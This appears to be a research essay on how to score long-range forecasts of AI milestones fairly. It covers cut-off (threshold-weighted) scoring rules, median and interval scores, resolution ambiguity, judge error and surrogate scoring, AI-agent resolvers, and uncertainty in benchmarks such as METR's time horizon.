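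| | CRPS, all lifetimes known | CRPS, only products that failed within 4 months | Survival CRPS after 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | 1.374 | 1.749 | 0.059 |
| Muli | 0.949 | 0.841 | 0.025 |
| Hannah | 0.495 | 0.315 | 0.007 |
| Penny | 0.576 | 0.237 | 0.005 |
| Omar | 1.001 | 1.127 | 0.025 |

After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. Scoring only those puts Penny first, with 0.237 against Hannah's 0.315. For example, a product whose first two waits total three months can fail within four months only if its last wait is shorter than a month, and waits that short average 0.42 months. Penny's expectation of half a month is close to that, while Hannah's correct expectation of one month looks too long. In the same way, scoring only the AI milestones that have happened favors forecasters whose timelines are too short.

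The survival CRPS, which Avati and colleagues proposed in 2020, also uses the pending cases. If the event has happened by the scoring date τ, the forecaster gets the ordinary CRPS. If it hasn't, the penalty is the integral of F(s)² from 0 to τ, where F(s) is the probability they gave to the event happening by time s. Penny still ranks first under this rule, although it seems reasonable.

The ordinary CRPS penalizes probability that a forecaster puts after the scoring date for being too late if the event has already happened, and ignores it if the event hasn't. This probability can therefore only worsen the score, and it does so least when placed immediately after the scoring date.

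Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2030, with the other 80% spread evenly over the next 40 years. If the milestone happens before the end of 2030, the years after 2030 add 8.5 years to their penalty. If they had instead reported the 80% as spread evenly over 2031 alone, those years would add only 0.2. If the milestone hasn't happened by the end of 2030, both reports get the same penalty, so the dishonest report never scores worse than the honest one.

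### Cutting the forecast off at the scoring date

The repair is to ignore everything after the scoring date in every case, whether or not the event has happened. For the CRPS, this means stopping the integral at τ:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{t ≤ s})² ds

where t is the time of the event and 1{t ≤ s} is 1 if it had happened by time s and 0 otherwise. For the log score, it means

threshold-weighted log score = −ln f(t) if the event happened at a time t before τ, and −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it hasn't happened

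where f is the probability density. A forecaster whose event is still pending is scored on a yes-or-no question, which is how much probability they had left for later.

On the scoring date τ, the grader sees either the date the milestone happened or "not yet". The forecast gives a probability density to each earlier date and the remaining probability to "not yet". This covers every outcome the grader could see, so any strictly proper rule can score it. Forecasters get the best expected score by honestly reporting their curve up to τ. Taggart and colleagues call such a rule strictly locally proper, because it rewards honesty only about the period before the scoring date.

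| | CRPS cut off at 6 months | CRPS cut off at 12 months | Log score cut off at 6 months | Log score cut off at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | 0.627 | 1.339 | 1.475 | 2.243 |
| Muli | 0.440 | 0.920 | 1.140 | 1.827 |
| Hannah | 0.232 | 0.479 | 0.546 | 0.969 |
| Penny | 0.275 | 0.558 | 0.711 | 1.260 |
| Omar | 0.380 | 0.943 | 0.786 | 1.397 |

Hannah now leads in every column, and Muli always beats Lucy, but other rankings can depend on the scoring date. Under the CRPS, Omar beats Muli at six months and loses to him at twelve, because Omar's predicted lifetimes are too long and the error takes time to show. Similarly, a forecaster whose predicted dates for AI milestones are too late could rank first in 2030 and fall behind by 2040.

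The scores are called threshold-weighted because they give each date a weight, here 1 before the scoring date and 0 after it. Other weights also work if every date before the scoring date gets a positive weight. A regulator who must decide on new rules in 2028 could give more weight to the years around 2028.

These results also assume that the scoring date is fixed. After the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that a week earlier forecasters had still put the proof at 2035 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The forecast was wrong, but few people compare forecasts with events in a week when nothing happens, so a record of comparisons prompted by news has the same bias as scoring only past events. Graders can avoid this bias by announcing scoring dates in advance and scoring every question on those dates, including those where nothing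 has happened.

Taggart and colleagues also used the method to compare real forecasts from two systems that predict when rivers near Sydney will first reach flood level in the next seven days. In over 81% of cases, the water didn't reach even the minor flood level within the week. The two systems' cut-off CRPS still differed by a statistically significant amount (3.29 hours against 3.74 for minor floods). But the comparison used 665 forecast times at eight locations. With a dozen pending AI milestones, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

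### Four years with no event

Suppose that in 2026 two people forecast a milestone. Hal gives it a 40% chance of happening within four years, and Iris gives it 10%. Both spread that probability evenly over the period, so Hal gives 10% to each year and Iris gives 2.5%. By 2030 the milestone hasn't happened.

Hal gave a 60% probability to the milestone happening later, so his log penalty is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Iris gave 90%, so hers is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. For the CRPS, Hal's cumulative probability rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.4, and the area under its square is 0.4² × 4/3, or 0.21 years. Iris's rises to 0.1, which gives 0.1² × 4/3, or 0.013 years.

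| | Log score, no event | Log score, event after 2 years | CRPS, no event | CRPS, event after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal (40%) | 0.51 | 2.30 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Iris (10%) | 0.11 | 3.69 | 0.013 | 1.71 |

If the milestone has not happened after four years, Iris scores modestly better than Hal. She gave that outcome a 90% chance and he gave it 60%, so it is only weak evidence against him. The ratio is 1.5, so a person who had trusted them equally should now give Iris 60% of their trust and Hal 40%. If the milestone had happened after two years, Hal would have gained much more than he loses here. Over many milestones like this one, Hal does better on the log score if more than about 23% happen within four years, and on the CRPS if more than 25% do.

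If the Clay institute has not recognized a solution by the end of 2030, the log penalty on the Millennium question will be 0.23 for the median expert's 20.4% forecast and 0.51 for Mayland's 40%. Mayland would get the worse score even if he was right about the mathematics and had only underestimated how long recognition would take.

### Median dates, ranges and means

Many people would rather give a median date than a whole curve, and the same method works for these forecasts. The grader replaces any forecast or outcome later than the scoring date with the scoring date, then computes the ordinary quantile loss.

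Suppose Jo's median is 2028, Kim's is 2045, and the scoring date is the start of 2030. If the milestone has not happened by then, Jo's median is two years off and gets a penalty of 1, since the loss for a median is half the error. Kim's median is counted as 2030, so her penalty is 0. If the milestone had happened at the start of 2027, Jo's penalty would be 0.5 and Kim's would be 1.5, because her median would still be counted as 2030.

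Other percentiles work the same way, because cutting off the curve doesn't move any percentile that comes before the cut. Ranges work too, since a range is a pair of percentiles. The score counts only the part of the range's width that falls before the scoring date, plus any miss up to that date. Suppose the milestone has not happened by 2030. Under the version of the interval score that multiplies by α/2, an 80% range from 2028 to 2040 would have a penalty of 0.2 years, and one from 2027 to 2029 would have a penalty of 1.2 years.

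A grader learns very little from high percentiles at an early scoring date. In the simulation, the 90th percentiles given by Lucy and Muli were both later than six months for about 97% of the products, so both counted as six months. Their average scores differed by only 0.0001, and Taggart and colleagues needed 500,000 cases to establish that Muli was better. Their 10th percentiles often differed. LEAP's median expert put the 25th percentile for AGI at 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100. If a grader scored that answer in 2030 and AGI hadn't arrived, an expert who said 2039 and one who said 2089 would both get a penalty of 0. A survey that is due to be graded in 2030 should ask for the 5th or 10th percentile.

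Graders also don't have to decide what a very late date means. For a second real example, Taggart and colleagues forecast when the wind on Botany Bay in Sydney would first exceed 15 knots during an 18-hour period. When the weather model showed no such wind, they entered 1,000 hours, but any number above 18 would have given the same score. An AI forecaster who answers "2150" and one who answers "not in my lifetime" can be treated alike in 2030. (They also used the 2023 results to correct the 2024 forecasts, which cut the average penalty from 6.02 to 2.66 hours. That isn't feasible for AI milestones yet, because it takes a large set of past cases.)

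A mean date can change with how long the slowest outcomes take, even when the median stays the same. Suppose Lee and Max both see an 80% chance that a milestone arrives in exactly two years and a 20% chance that it takes more than ten. Lee thinks the slow case would take 12 years, and Max thinks it would take 30. Both have a median of 2 years, but Lee's mean is 4 years and Max's is 7.6.

Suppose the grader scores Lee's and Max's forecasts after ten years. Lee and Max agree about what the grader might see by then, so any given answer has the same expected penalty for both of them. No rule can therefore make 4 the best answer for Lee and 7.6 the best answer for Max. Taggart and colleagues prove that, in general, no scoring rule rewards an honest mean if some outcomes are still pending. Moving late dates back to the scoring date doesn't help, because a mean depends on the late dates even when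 the mean is early.

Scoring mean forecasts by absolute error can misrank forecasters even when all the outcomes are known. When Taggart and colleagues graded the forecasters' mean lifetimes this way, Penny beat Hannah (0.706 against 0.729), because absolute error rewards medians. Squared error correctly put Hannah first. LEAP uses squared error for single-number answers, which suits quantities with a fixed measurement date but wouldn't work for the date of a pending milestone.

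No method can test beliefs about dates after the cut-off. Suppose two people both give AGI a 10% chance by 2030, but one gives it 90% by 2035 and the other only 15% by 2100. If their curves match until 2030, all these rules give them identical scores that year. Yet the difference between their forecasts matters most to a government planning for the 2030s. Taggart and colleagues therefore say that the cut-off scores measure accuracy only for users whose decisions fall before the cut-off. Announcing a series of scoring dates, such as 2030, 2035 and 2040, at least means that someone will eventually check the later years.

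### Yearly questions and running scores

Panels that don't want to collect curves can ask a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "by the end of 2027?" and "by the end of 2028?". Adding up the Brier scores of yearly questions approximates the cut-off CRPS. For Hal's four years, the cut-off CRPS is 0.21, and the approximation is 0.30 with yearly questions and 0.23 with quarterly ones.

A ladder can bring back the early-resolution bias if each question is scored as soon as it resolves. Suppose the ladder has one question for each year from 2027 to 2040. If the milestone happens in 2029, all twelve questions from 2029 onward resolve "yes" at once. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2029, only three questions have resolved, all "no". Scoring at resolution therefore favors forecasters who expected early dates. The fix is to score each question on its own date, even if the answer is already known.

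For the log score, the better ladder is made of questions about one year at a time, such as "If it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, will it happen in 2028?" Hal's probabilities for the four years would be 10%, 11.1%, 12.5% and 14.3%, since each year's 10% is a growing share of the remaining probability. The penalties for four years of "no" are 0.105, 0.118, 0.134 and 0.154, which add up to the same 0.51 as before.

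This rule also partly scores a forecast before the milestone happens. The running penalty can grow a little each year but never falls, and the same is true of the cut-off CRPS. A low running penalty doesn't show skill by itself, because a forecaster who gives no chance to anything happening before 2039 has a penalty of 0 until then unless a milestone happens sooner. Running scores are informative only when they cover a list of milestones fixed in advance, some of which have happened.

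Scoring a pending 2040 question as "no" favors people who expected late dates or none. In 2030, for example, this would give the median expert's 60% forecast a Brier score of 0.36, although the milestone could still happen in the next ten years.

Another shortcut is to work out what a 2040 forecast implies for earlier dates, for example by assuming the same chance every year. Counting from mid-2025, 60% by 2040 implies 28% by the end of 2030 if the yearly chance is constant, or 21% if the probability rises in a straight line. The median expert gave 20.4%, close to the straight-line figure. But for Mayland's 80% by 2040, a constant yearly chance implies 23% by the end of 2027, and he gave 2% because he had read the prize rules. A grader who filled in 23% would discard the most careful part of his forecast.

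Even a date forecast can be hard to score if the probabilities for earlier dates are missing. A Metaculus question asks when an AI system working alone will solve a Millennium problem, and forecasters gave a 26.5% chance that this happens by January 2030. If it hasn't happened by then, their log penalty will be 0.31. Their CRPS penalty could be anywhere from almost 0, if they put all of that 26.5% in late 2029, to 0.37 years, if they put it all at the question's opening in October 2024. Organizers who plan to score on a certain date should ask for the probabilities up to that date.

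### When the event might never happen

A milestone may never arrive, and a forecaster should be able to say so. LEAP's median expert left a 20% chance that AGI would not arrive before 2100. If that 20% means "never", the expert's forecast has no finite mean date, because any chance of "never" makes the mean infinite.

The ordinary CRPS can also become infinite. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to "never", and AGI arrives in 2050. Their curve stays at least 0.2 below 1 from then on, which adds at least 0.04 to the penalty for every later year, so the total is infinite. With a cut-off in 2100, the same 20% adds about 2 years, and the score is finite. Taggart and colleagues point out that the cut-off scores need no changes to handle this case. A curve that never reaches 1 can be scored up to τ in the same way as any other.

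The grader does not have to distinguish "never" from "later", which no observation could do. Metaculus's forecasters put 7.3% after January 2070. Some of that probability may come from people who expect a solution in 2071, and some from people who think AI will never solve such a problem alone. Both groups get the same credit if 2070 comes without a solution.

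## When it is unclear what happened

The cut-off scores assume that a grader can tell, on the scoring date, whether a milestone has happened, but sometimes nobody can. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, despite writing them carefully. Questions about AI are probably harder to resolve than average, because the tests used to measure AI change so quickly.

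### How a question loses its answer

AI Digest's 2025 survey had 11 questions, and in 2026 the answers to four of them were missing or in doubt.

One forecasting question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from "medium" to "high" during the year. The median respondent gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the safety framework that defined the ratings, and the organizers closed the question without an answer. Companies control many of the measures used in forecasts about them, so a forecaster can be right about the technology and still get no score because a company edited a policy document.

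Another question asked for the best score on RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts. The recorded outcome was 1.13, but Epoch AI notes that it comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if tested. Which tasks are missing also matters, because the highest possible score ranges from 1.25 on one task to 2.53 on another. It averages 1.82 over all seven tasks, but could average from 1.54 to 2.03 over five, depending on which two are missing. A question about whether the best score would exceed 1.1 would have resolved "yes", yet Gemini 3 Pro's average over all seven tasks would be below 1.1 if it averaged less than 1.025 on the missing two.

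In the third case, Epoch AI revised the best OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so its error doubled from 6.3 to 12.6 points.

The answer for SWE-bench Verified, 80.9%, is undisputed, but the benchmark lost much of its standing. When Epoch AI reviewed the survey, it estimated that 5–10% of the problems were flawed. It doubted that flaws explained why scores had stopped near 80%, since at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Exposure in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so it is hard to say whether 80.9% is too high or too low.

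Some outcomes are secret. *AI 2027* predicted how large the biggest training run would be, and Lifland and Kokotajlo had to guess the actual size to grade this prediction. Their best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they described their uncertainty as extremely wide.

### What counts as general AI

Vague wording causes longer disputes. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus had two open questions about when general AI would arrive, each with more than 1,700 forecasters. The median forecast was September 2027 for a "weakly general" system and November 2030 for a "general" one.

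The criteria for the weaker system look concrete. A single system must do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission test, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
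- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Nearly every condition has a loophole or an obstacle. The Loebner contest no longer runs, and Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, as "Ambiguous". A judge in a Turing test could identify a commercial chatbot by asking it to break its provider's rules, which has little to do with intelligence. Models trained on most of the web have almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams. A developer could train a system on very similar games first and still meet the game condition. Someone would also have to run all four tests on one system, and companies have little reason to do so.

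The criteria for the stronger system include general robotic abilities and passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. Metaculus's administrators decide whether the Turing test was well designed. One published version of the question could be settled by a demonstration, by a confident and credible statement from the developers that a system meets the criteria, or by a majority vote of the question's author and two experts the author chose.

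In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Their remarks therefore don't count as a developer's statement about the criteria, although someone who read only the question's title might think they settled it. Test results can also leave the answer unclear. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps its reasoning between requests.

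Nobody knows how many of the forecasters have read the resolution criteria. If some are forecasting when the criteria will be met and others when AGI in the general sense will arrive, the median date mixes forecasts of two different events. The platform also has 11 questions that begin "Five years after AGI", on subjects from extinction to inequality. If these take their starting date from the general AI question, a disputed decision about how that question resolves will affect all of them.

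Metaculus averages scores over the period a question is scheduled to be open, so changing the closing date changes how much each year's forecast counts. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was at one point due to close on December 24, 2199.

### What doubt does to a proper score

Suppose the judge of a yes-or-no question sometimes gets it wrong. Let e₀ be the chance that the judge records "yes" when the true answer is "no", and e₁ the chance of recording "no" when the true answer is "yes". If a forecaster believes the milestone has probability q, the chance of a recorded "yes" is

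r = q(1 − e₁) + (1 − q)e₀

A proper rule rewards accurate forecasts of the outcome used for scoring. Here that outcome is the judge's record, so the best report is r, the probability that the judge records the milestone as reached. If the judge's error rate is 5% in each direction, a forecaster who believes the milestone has a 5% chance does best by reporting 9.5%. Half of that comes from real milestones correctly recorded (0.05 × 0.95) and half from false alarms (0.95 × 0.05). Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, makes the same point about weather records. When observations are imperfect, proper rules favor good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth.

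Annulment distorts reports in a different way, because it removes some cases altogether. If the organizers annul a share a₁ of the "yes" cases and a₀ of the "no" cases, the odds of "yes" among the remaining cases are

q/(1 − q) × (1 − a₁)/(1 − a₀)

If "yes" and "no" cases are equally likely to be annulled, the odds don't change and annulment doesn't distort incentives. But suppose 40% of "yes" cases and 10% of "no" cases are annulled, which could happen if people stop running a benchmark once models get close to full marks. A forecaster who believes "yes" has a 30% chance should then expect 18% of all cases to be scored "yes" and 63% to be scored "no", so their best report is 18/81, or 22%. Scoring only the milestones that have already happened is the extreme case. It removes every "no" case, and so favors early dates.

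The table shows the best report for each of three beliefs, and how much more a forecaster expects to lose per scored question by reporting honestly instead.

| Belief | Best report, 5% errors | Cost of honesty, Brier | Cost of honesty, log | Best report, biased annulment | Cost of honesty, Brier | Cost of honesty, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.0024 | 0.057 | 0.7% | 0.00001 | 0.0006 |
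| 5% | 9.5% | 0.0020 | 0.017 | 3.4% | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| 30% | 32% | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 22% | 0.006 | 0.015 |

Wrong answers from the judge affect forecasts of unlikely milestones most, and the effect is larger under the log score than under the Brier score. For a forecaster who believes a milestone has a 1% chance, reporting that belief instead of the chance that the judge will say yes raises the expected log penalty by 0.057. That increase is about equal to the honest forecaster's expected penalty with a perfect judge (0.056). Under the Brier score, the increase is about a quarter of the corresponding penalty. Biased annulment has little effect on forecasts of rare milestones, since cutting the odds by a third turns 1% into 0.7%, but it matters a good deal for a milestone with a 30% chance, where the same cut gives 22%.

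Errors in judging outcomes can also reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose a class of milestones has a true chance of 1%, and Nora forecasts 1% each time while Pia forecasts 10%. With a perfect judge, Nora's average penalty is lower by 0.0081 under the Brier score and by 0.071 under the log score. If the judge is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, Pia's is lower, by 0.0007 under the Brier score and 0.046 under the log score. The ranking flips at an error rate of 4.6% under the Brier score and 3.0% under the log score. The case for the log score is otherwise stronger for rare, dangerous capabilities, but it needs a more reliable judge than the Brier score does.

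### Correcting for known errors

A grader who knows the error rates can undo the distortion. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018), by Liu, Wang and Chen, defines a surrogate rule as one whose expected score, computed from the noisy answers, rises and falls exactly with the expected score of a strictly proper rule on the true answers. Write S₁ for the ordinary penalty if the answer is "yes" and S₀ for the penalty if it is "no". One formula that works is

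penalty if the judge records "yes" = [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

penalty if the judge records "no" = [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

When the true answer is "yes", the judge records "yes" with probability 1 − e₁ and "no" with probability e₁. If we weight the two penalties by those probabilities and add them, every term cancels except S₁. When the true answer is "no", the corresponding sum leaves only S₀.

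If the judge records the wrong outcome 5% of the time, a forecast of 5% gets a corrected Brier penalty of 0.9525 for a recorded "yes" and −0.0475 for a recorded "no". The negative penalty makes up for the times when the judge wrongly records "yes". A forecaster whose belief of 5% is right averages a penalty of 0.0475, the same as they would get from a perfect judge.

The correction makes scores noisier because it widens the gap between the two penalties by a factor of 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁). This factor is 1.11 when both error rates are 5% and 5 when both are 40%. When both are 50%, the judge is no more accurate than a coin toss and the factor is undefined.

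*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project on whether published research findings can be repeated. The project used surrogate scoring for questions that would never resolve. The researchers compared surrogate scores with ordinary Brier scores on questions about whether works of art would sell above a certain price, where the true answers were available. A participant's average surrogate score should approach their average Brier score as the number of questions grows. The researchers acknowledge that someone still has to find a stand-in for the truth whose error rates are known.

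This is a serious obstacle for AI milestones. If the true error rate is about 5%, estimating it to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 questions with carefully checked answers. Bosse and colleagues found that careful checking took 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI assistance, so checking 1,800 questions would take almost 400 hours. The estimate would apply only to similar questions with similar judges, and no one has 1,800 resolved questions about AGI.

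Overestimating the error rates can be worse than ignoring them. Suppose the grader corrects for 5% errors but the judge is wrong only 2% of the time. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance should then report 2%. Without the correction, they should report 6.8%. With it, anyone who believes the chance is less than about 3% does best by reporting 0%. Under the log score, their expected penalty falls without limit as their report approaches 0%, so the grader must also keep forecasts from getting too close to 0% or 100%.

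Ferro gives a general method for building corrected proper scoring rules when outcomes fall into categories. The examples include tornadoes and aircraft icing, which observers can miss. Weather services at least see the same kinds of events thousands of times. Among AI questions, the correction is best justified for large sets of short-run questions that a machine resolves, because the organizers can check a random sample by hand.

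### Panels, people and machines

Adding judges can reduce errors. If three judges are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time.

The independence is doubtful, as the automatic system built by Bosse and colleagues shows. In autumn 2025, their AI agents wrote 1,499 forecasting questions, mostly about politics, economics and law, that would resolve by the end of the year. In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro researched each answer on the web, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 joined in on the 131 questions where they disagreed. The system resolved 436 questions "yes" and 1,058 "no", and annulled five.

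An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand. The system had made four errors: one wrong "yes", one wrong "no" and two questions that it should have annulled. The researchers estimate from this an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They estimate that 3.9% of their questions needed annulling.

Two of the Gemini agents had identical instructions but disagreed on 70 questions. If their errors had been independent, that would mean each was wrong about 2.4% of the time, and a majority of three would be wrong only about 0.2% of the time. Two wrong answers in 100 is about ten times that rate. The sample is small, but copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes.

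They certainly share a bias against annulment. Without the Claude agent, the system would have annulled nothing, because the Gemini agents tended to take search results at face value. One question asked whether a US department would list any road-safety grants on its website during a certain period. Gemini looked at the current page, saw a "last updated" date within the period and resolved the question. Claude either noticed that this wasn't enough to settle the question or found archived copies of the page from the period.

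The agents struggled most with databases and with proving that something had *not* happened. A lack of news is good evidence that the United States did not attack Greenland, since an attack would have been widely reported, but it is poor evidence about an obscure tender or an addition to a sanctions list. Many AI milestones are more like the tender, because a company could reach one internally without announcing it.

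In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) graded ten of her own forecasts with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. In January she had given an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would be able to organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. By August, Fable's assessment was that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that it probably hadn't. Cotra leaned toward Sol's assessment and called the result unclear. Another forecast was about AI making a four-minute video with a coherent plot. Fable's assessment at first was that AI had succeeded, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

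A human panel's answer can depend on who is on the panel. Suppose 60% of qualified mathematicians would say that AI's part in a proof was essential. A panel of five chosen at random would reach a majority for "yes" 68% of the time. *Long list of AI questions* words many of its questions in terms of a "resolution council" to make them easier to settle, but this works only if a council is willing to put in the effort. Some panels judge their own forecasts, as LEAP's does for AGI, which adds an incentive problem.

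Leaving the decision to named people takes less work. Traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* disagreed about whether a model built after the contest could count, but they accepted that Yudkowsky and Christiano, who had made the original bet, would decide. Because the two had opposing interests in the outcome, an answer they agreed on would be hard to dispute. If they had disagreed or given no clear answer, the traders would have had no one else to ask.

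### Recording a fraction

A grader who is unsure can record the doubt instead of choosing an answer. If the grader records a fraction y between 0 and 1, the penalty is y times the penalty for "yes" plus 1 − y times the penalty for "no". For the Brier score this equals

(p − y)² + y(1 − y)

Cotra's 80% forecast for the birthday party would get 0.04 if the answer is "yes", 0.64 if it is "no", and 0.34 if the grader counts it as half "yes" and half "no". A forecast of 50% would get 0.25 in every case.

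The best report under this rule is the fraction that the forecaster expects the grader to record. If the grader is well calibrated, so that 60% of the cases marked 0.6 are "yes" cases, that fraction equals the forecaster's honest probability for the milestone. Recording 0.6 when the grader is 60% sure therefore preserves the incentive to report honestly, with no correction for error rates, whereas rounding it to "yes" distorts that incentive.

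It is hard to check whether a grader is calibrated on unclear cases, because nobody learns the answer later. A fractional grade also works better for doubt about facts than for doubt about words. A private AI-run birthday party either took place or it didn't, so a grade of 0.6 can be the probability that it did. If everyone knows what GPT-6 Astra can do and people disagree only about whether to call it AGI, 0.6 isn't the probability of any unknown fact.

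Recording outcomes as fractions also makes forecasts harder to interpret. A forecaster might say 50% because they think the milestone is as likely as not, or because they are sure the grader will record a half. The term y(1 − y), where y is the recorded fraction, raises everyone's penalty on unclear questions by up to 0.25, so comparisons between forecasters who answered different questions should leave it out.

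### Several measures for one milestone

If a milestone is defined by a single benchmark, the question can't be resolved if that benchmark is no longer available. Using several benchmarks is safer, but how they are combined matters.

Metaculus's weaker AGI question requires a system to meet all four of its conditions. Suppose a system meets them all, and a judge wrongly denies each one 5% of the time, independently of the others. The judge will then wrongly reject the system 19% of the time. If three of the four conditions were enough, that would fall to 1.4%. Requiring every condition protects against declaring AGI too early, but it favors forecasters who predict late dates.

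Averages are difficult to use because someone has to choose the weights. Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimates of how closely events were following *AI 2027* ranged from 58% to 84%, depending on the averaging method.

Even a single measure can be an estimate that depends on a statistical model. METR's 50% time horizon is the most prominent example. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian compared statistical models of it and examined what it measures.

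METR measures the length of each software task by timing software engineers, usually over about four attempts, and averaging the times of the successful ones. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid attempts, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. It then fits a curve for each AI system, assuming that tasks become steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the human time increases.

Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship between task length and difficulty to be nonlinear. They found that it is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates for six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes differ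 substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest systems.

The confidence intervals might also understate the uncertainty. METR runs each system on a task several times, and in 83% of these sets, the runs all succeed or all fail. If the runs were independent, as the simpler models assume, the figure would be about 60%, so the repeated runs provide much less information than the same number of independent runs would.

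Forecasters need to know which estimate their forecasts will be scored against. With the same test results, a forecast of when AI would reach a 10-minute horizon could be right by one method and wrong by the other. The problem could be worse for long-horizon forecasts, because METR's longest tasks take humans about 30 hours. A question about month-long tasks in 2030 depends on tasks that nobody has written, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue.

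Their alternative model gives each system an ability score without converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, so METR's chart may be a better measure of general software ability than of task length. The Epoch Capabilities Index also doesn't rely on an outside unit, so it can combine many benchmarks and continue if any one of them is lost. However, a forecast of "170 on the index" means little to anyone who doesn't follow the index.

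Unlike a change of method, random measurement error does less harm to forecasts made further ahead. If a forecaster's uncertainty about the true time horizon has a standard deviation of one doubling, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of half a doubling, the best forecast of the published figure has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12 doublings, which is 12% wider. For a forecast a few months ahead, with an uncertainty of only half a doubling, the same measurement error widens the best forecast by 41%.

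Ferro also proposes a correction for numerical outcomes. It adapts the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which depends only on the forecast's mean and variance and contains a squared error. Unbiased measurement error increases that squared error, on average, by the variance of the measurement error, so a grader who knows this variance can subtract it.

### Rules or principles

Some of these failures result from how organizers choose between detailed rules and general principles when they write the question. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay by David Manheim, compares this choice to one in accounting. American accounting standards rely on detailed rules, while international ones rely more on general principles, such as consistency and good faith, and leave the details to judgment. Detailed rules take more work to write, but they leave less to decide when the question is resolved.

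Forecasters tend to want rules because they can plan around them, while the people who use the forecasts want the answer to match the question's intent. Under a strict rule, for example, a question about the number of COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could turn into a question about how fast countries rolled out tests.

Manheim argues that organizers should choose this balance openly, though they usually leave it to default. If a source stops publishing and recommends a replacement, he would use the replacement even if the question names the old source. He thinks "the best published estimate" can be a more reliable criterion than one named source's number, though it may need an arbitrator. He also wants organizers to name a final decision-maker in advance. In reply to a reader, he says that a question's intent should settle ambiguous wording but not override clear wording.

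By that standard, SWE-bench Verified still resolves at 80.9%, because the question clearly asked for the best score. The persuasion question is harder. It was meant to find out how persuasive OpenAI's models had become, and someone could have applied the old definition of "high" to the new models. But it asked for OpenAI's own rating, and forecasting an outside judge's rating would have been a different task.

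The reader who questioned Manheim thought that uncertainty about how a question will resolve usually does more damage than an answer that misses the point. They described losing confidence in the prediction market Polymarket after it seemed to change its criteria for a US election. They also doubted that a flexible approach could work beyond a small group of like-minded people, because wording that is clear to one person is unclear to another.

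Naming a source and writing a rule in advance is probably enough for a question that resolves in three months. Over 15 years, the source may well disappear, as the Loebner contest did, and a rule written in advance can make things worse. Manheim gives the example of a clause saying that if the data end, the last published value counts. The clause is unambiguous, but it would let a benchmark abandoned in 2028 settle a question about 2040. LEAP's FrontierMath question, which names a source and falls back on outside experts, is closer to what Manheim recommends.

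## What forecasters gain by reporting honestly when the answer is years away

Good wording and a trusted judge make it possible to grade a forecast in 2040, but they give nobody a reason to think hard about it today. Under a proper rule an honest report has the lowest expected penalty. Forecasters, though, care about what the penalty does to their income and reputation, so honesty pays only if some further conditions hold:

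- The reward falls by the same amount for every extra point of penalty.
- The forecaster values the payment, and values it equally whatever the outcome.
- The forecaster has no other stake in the outcome and can't change it.

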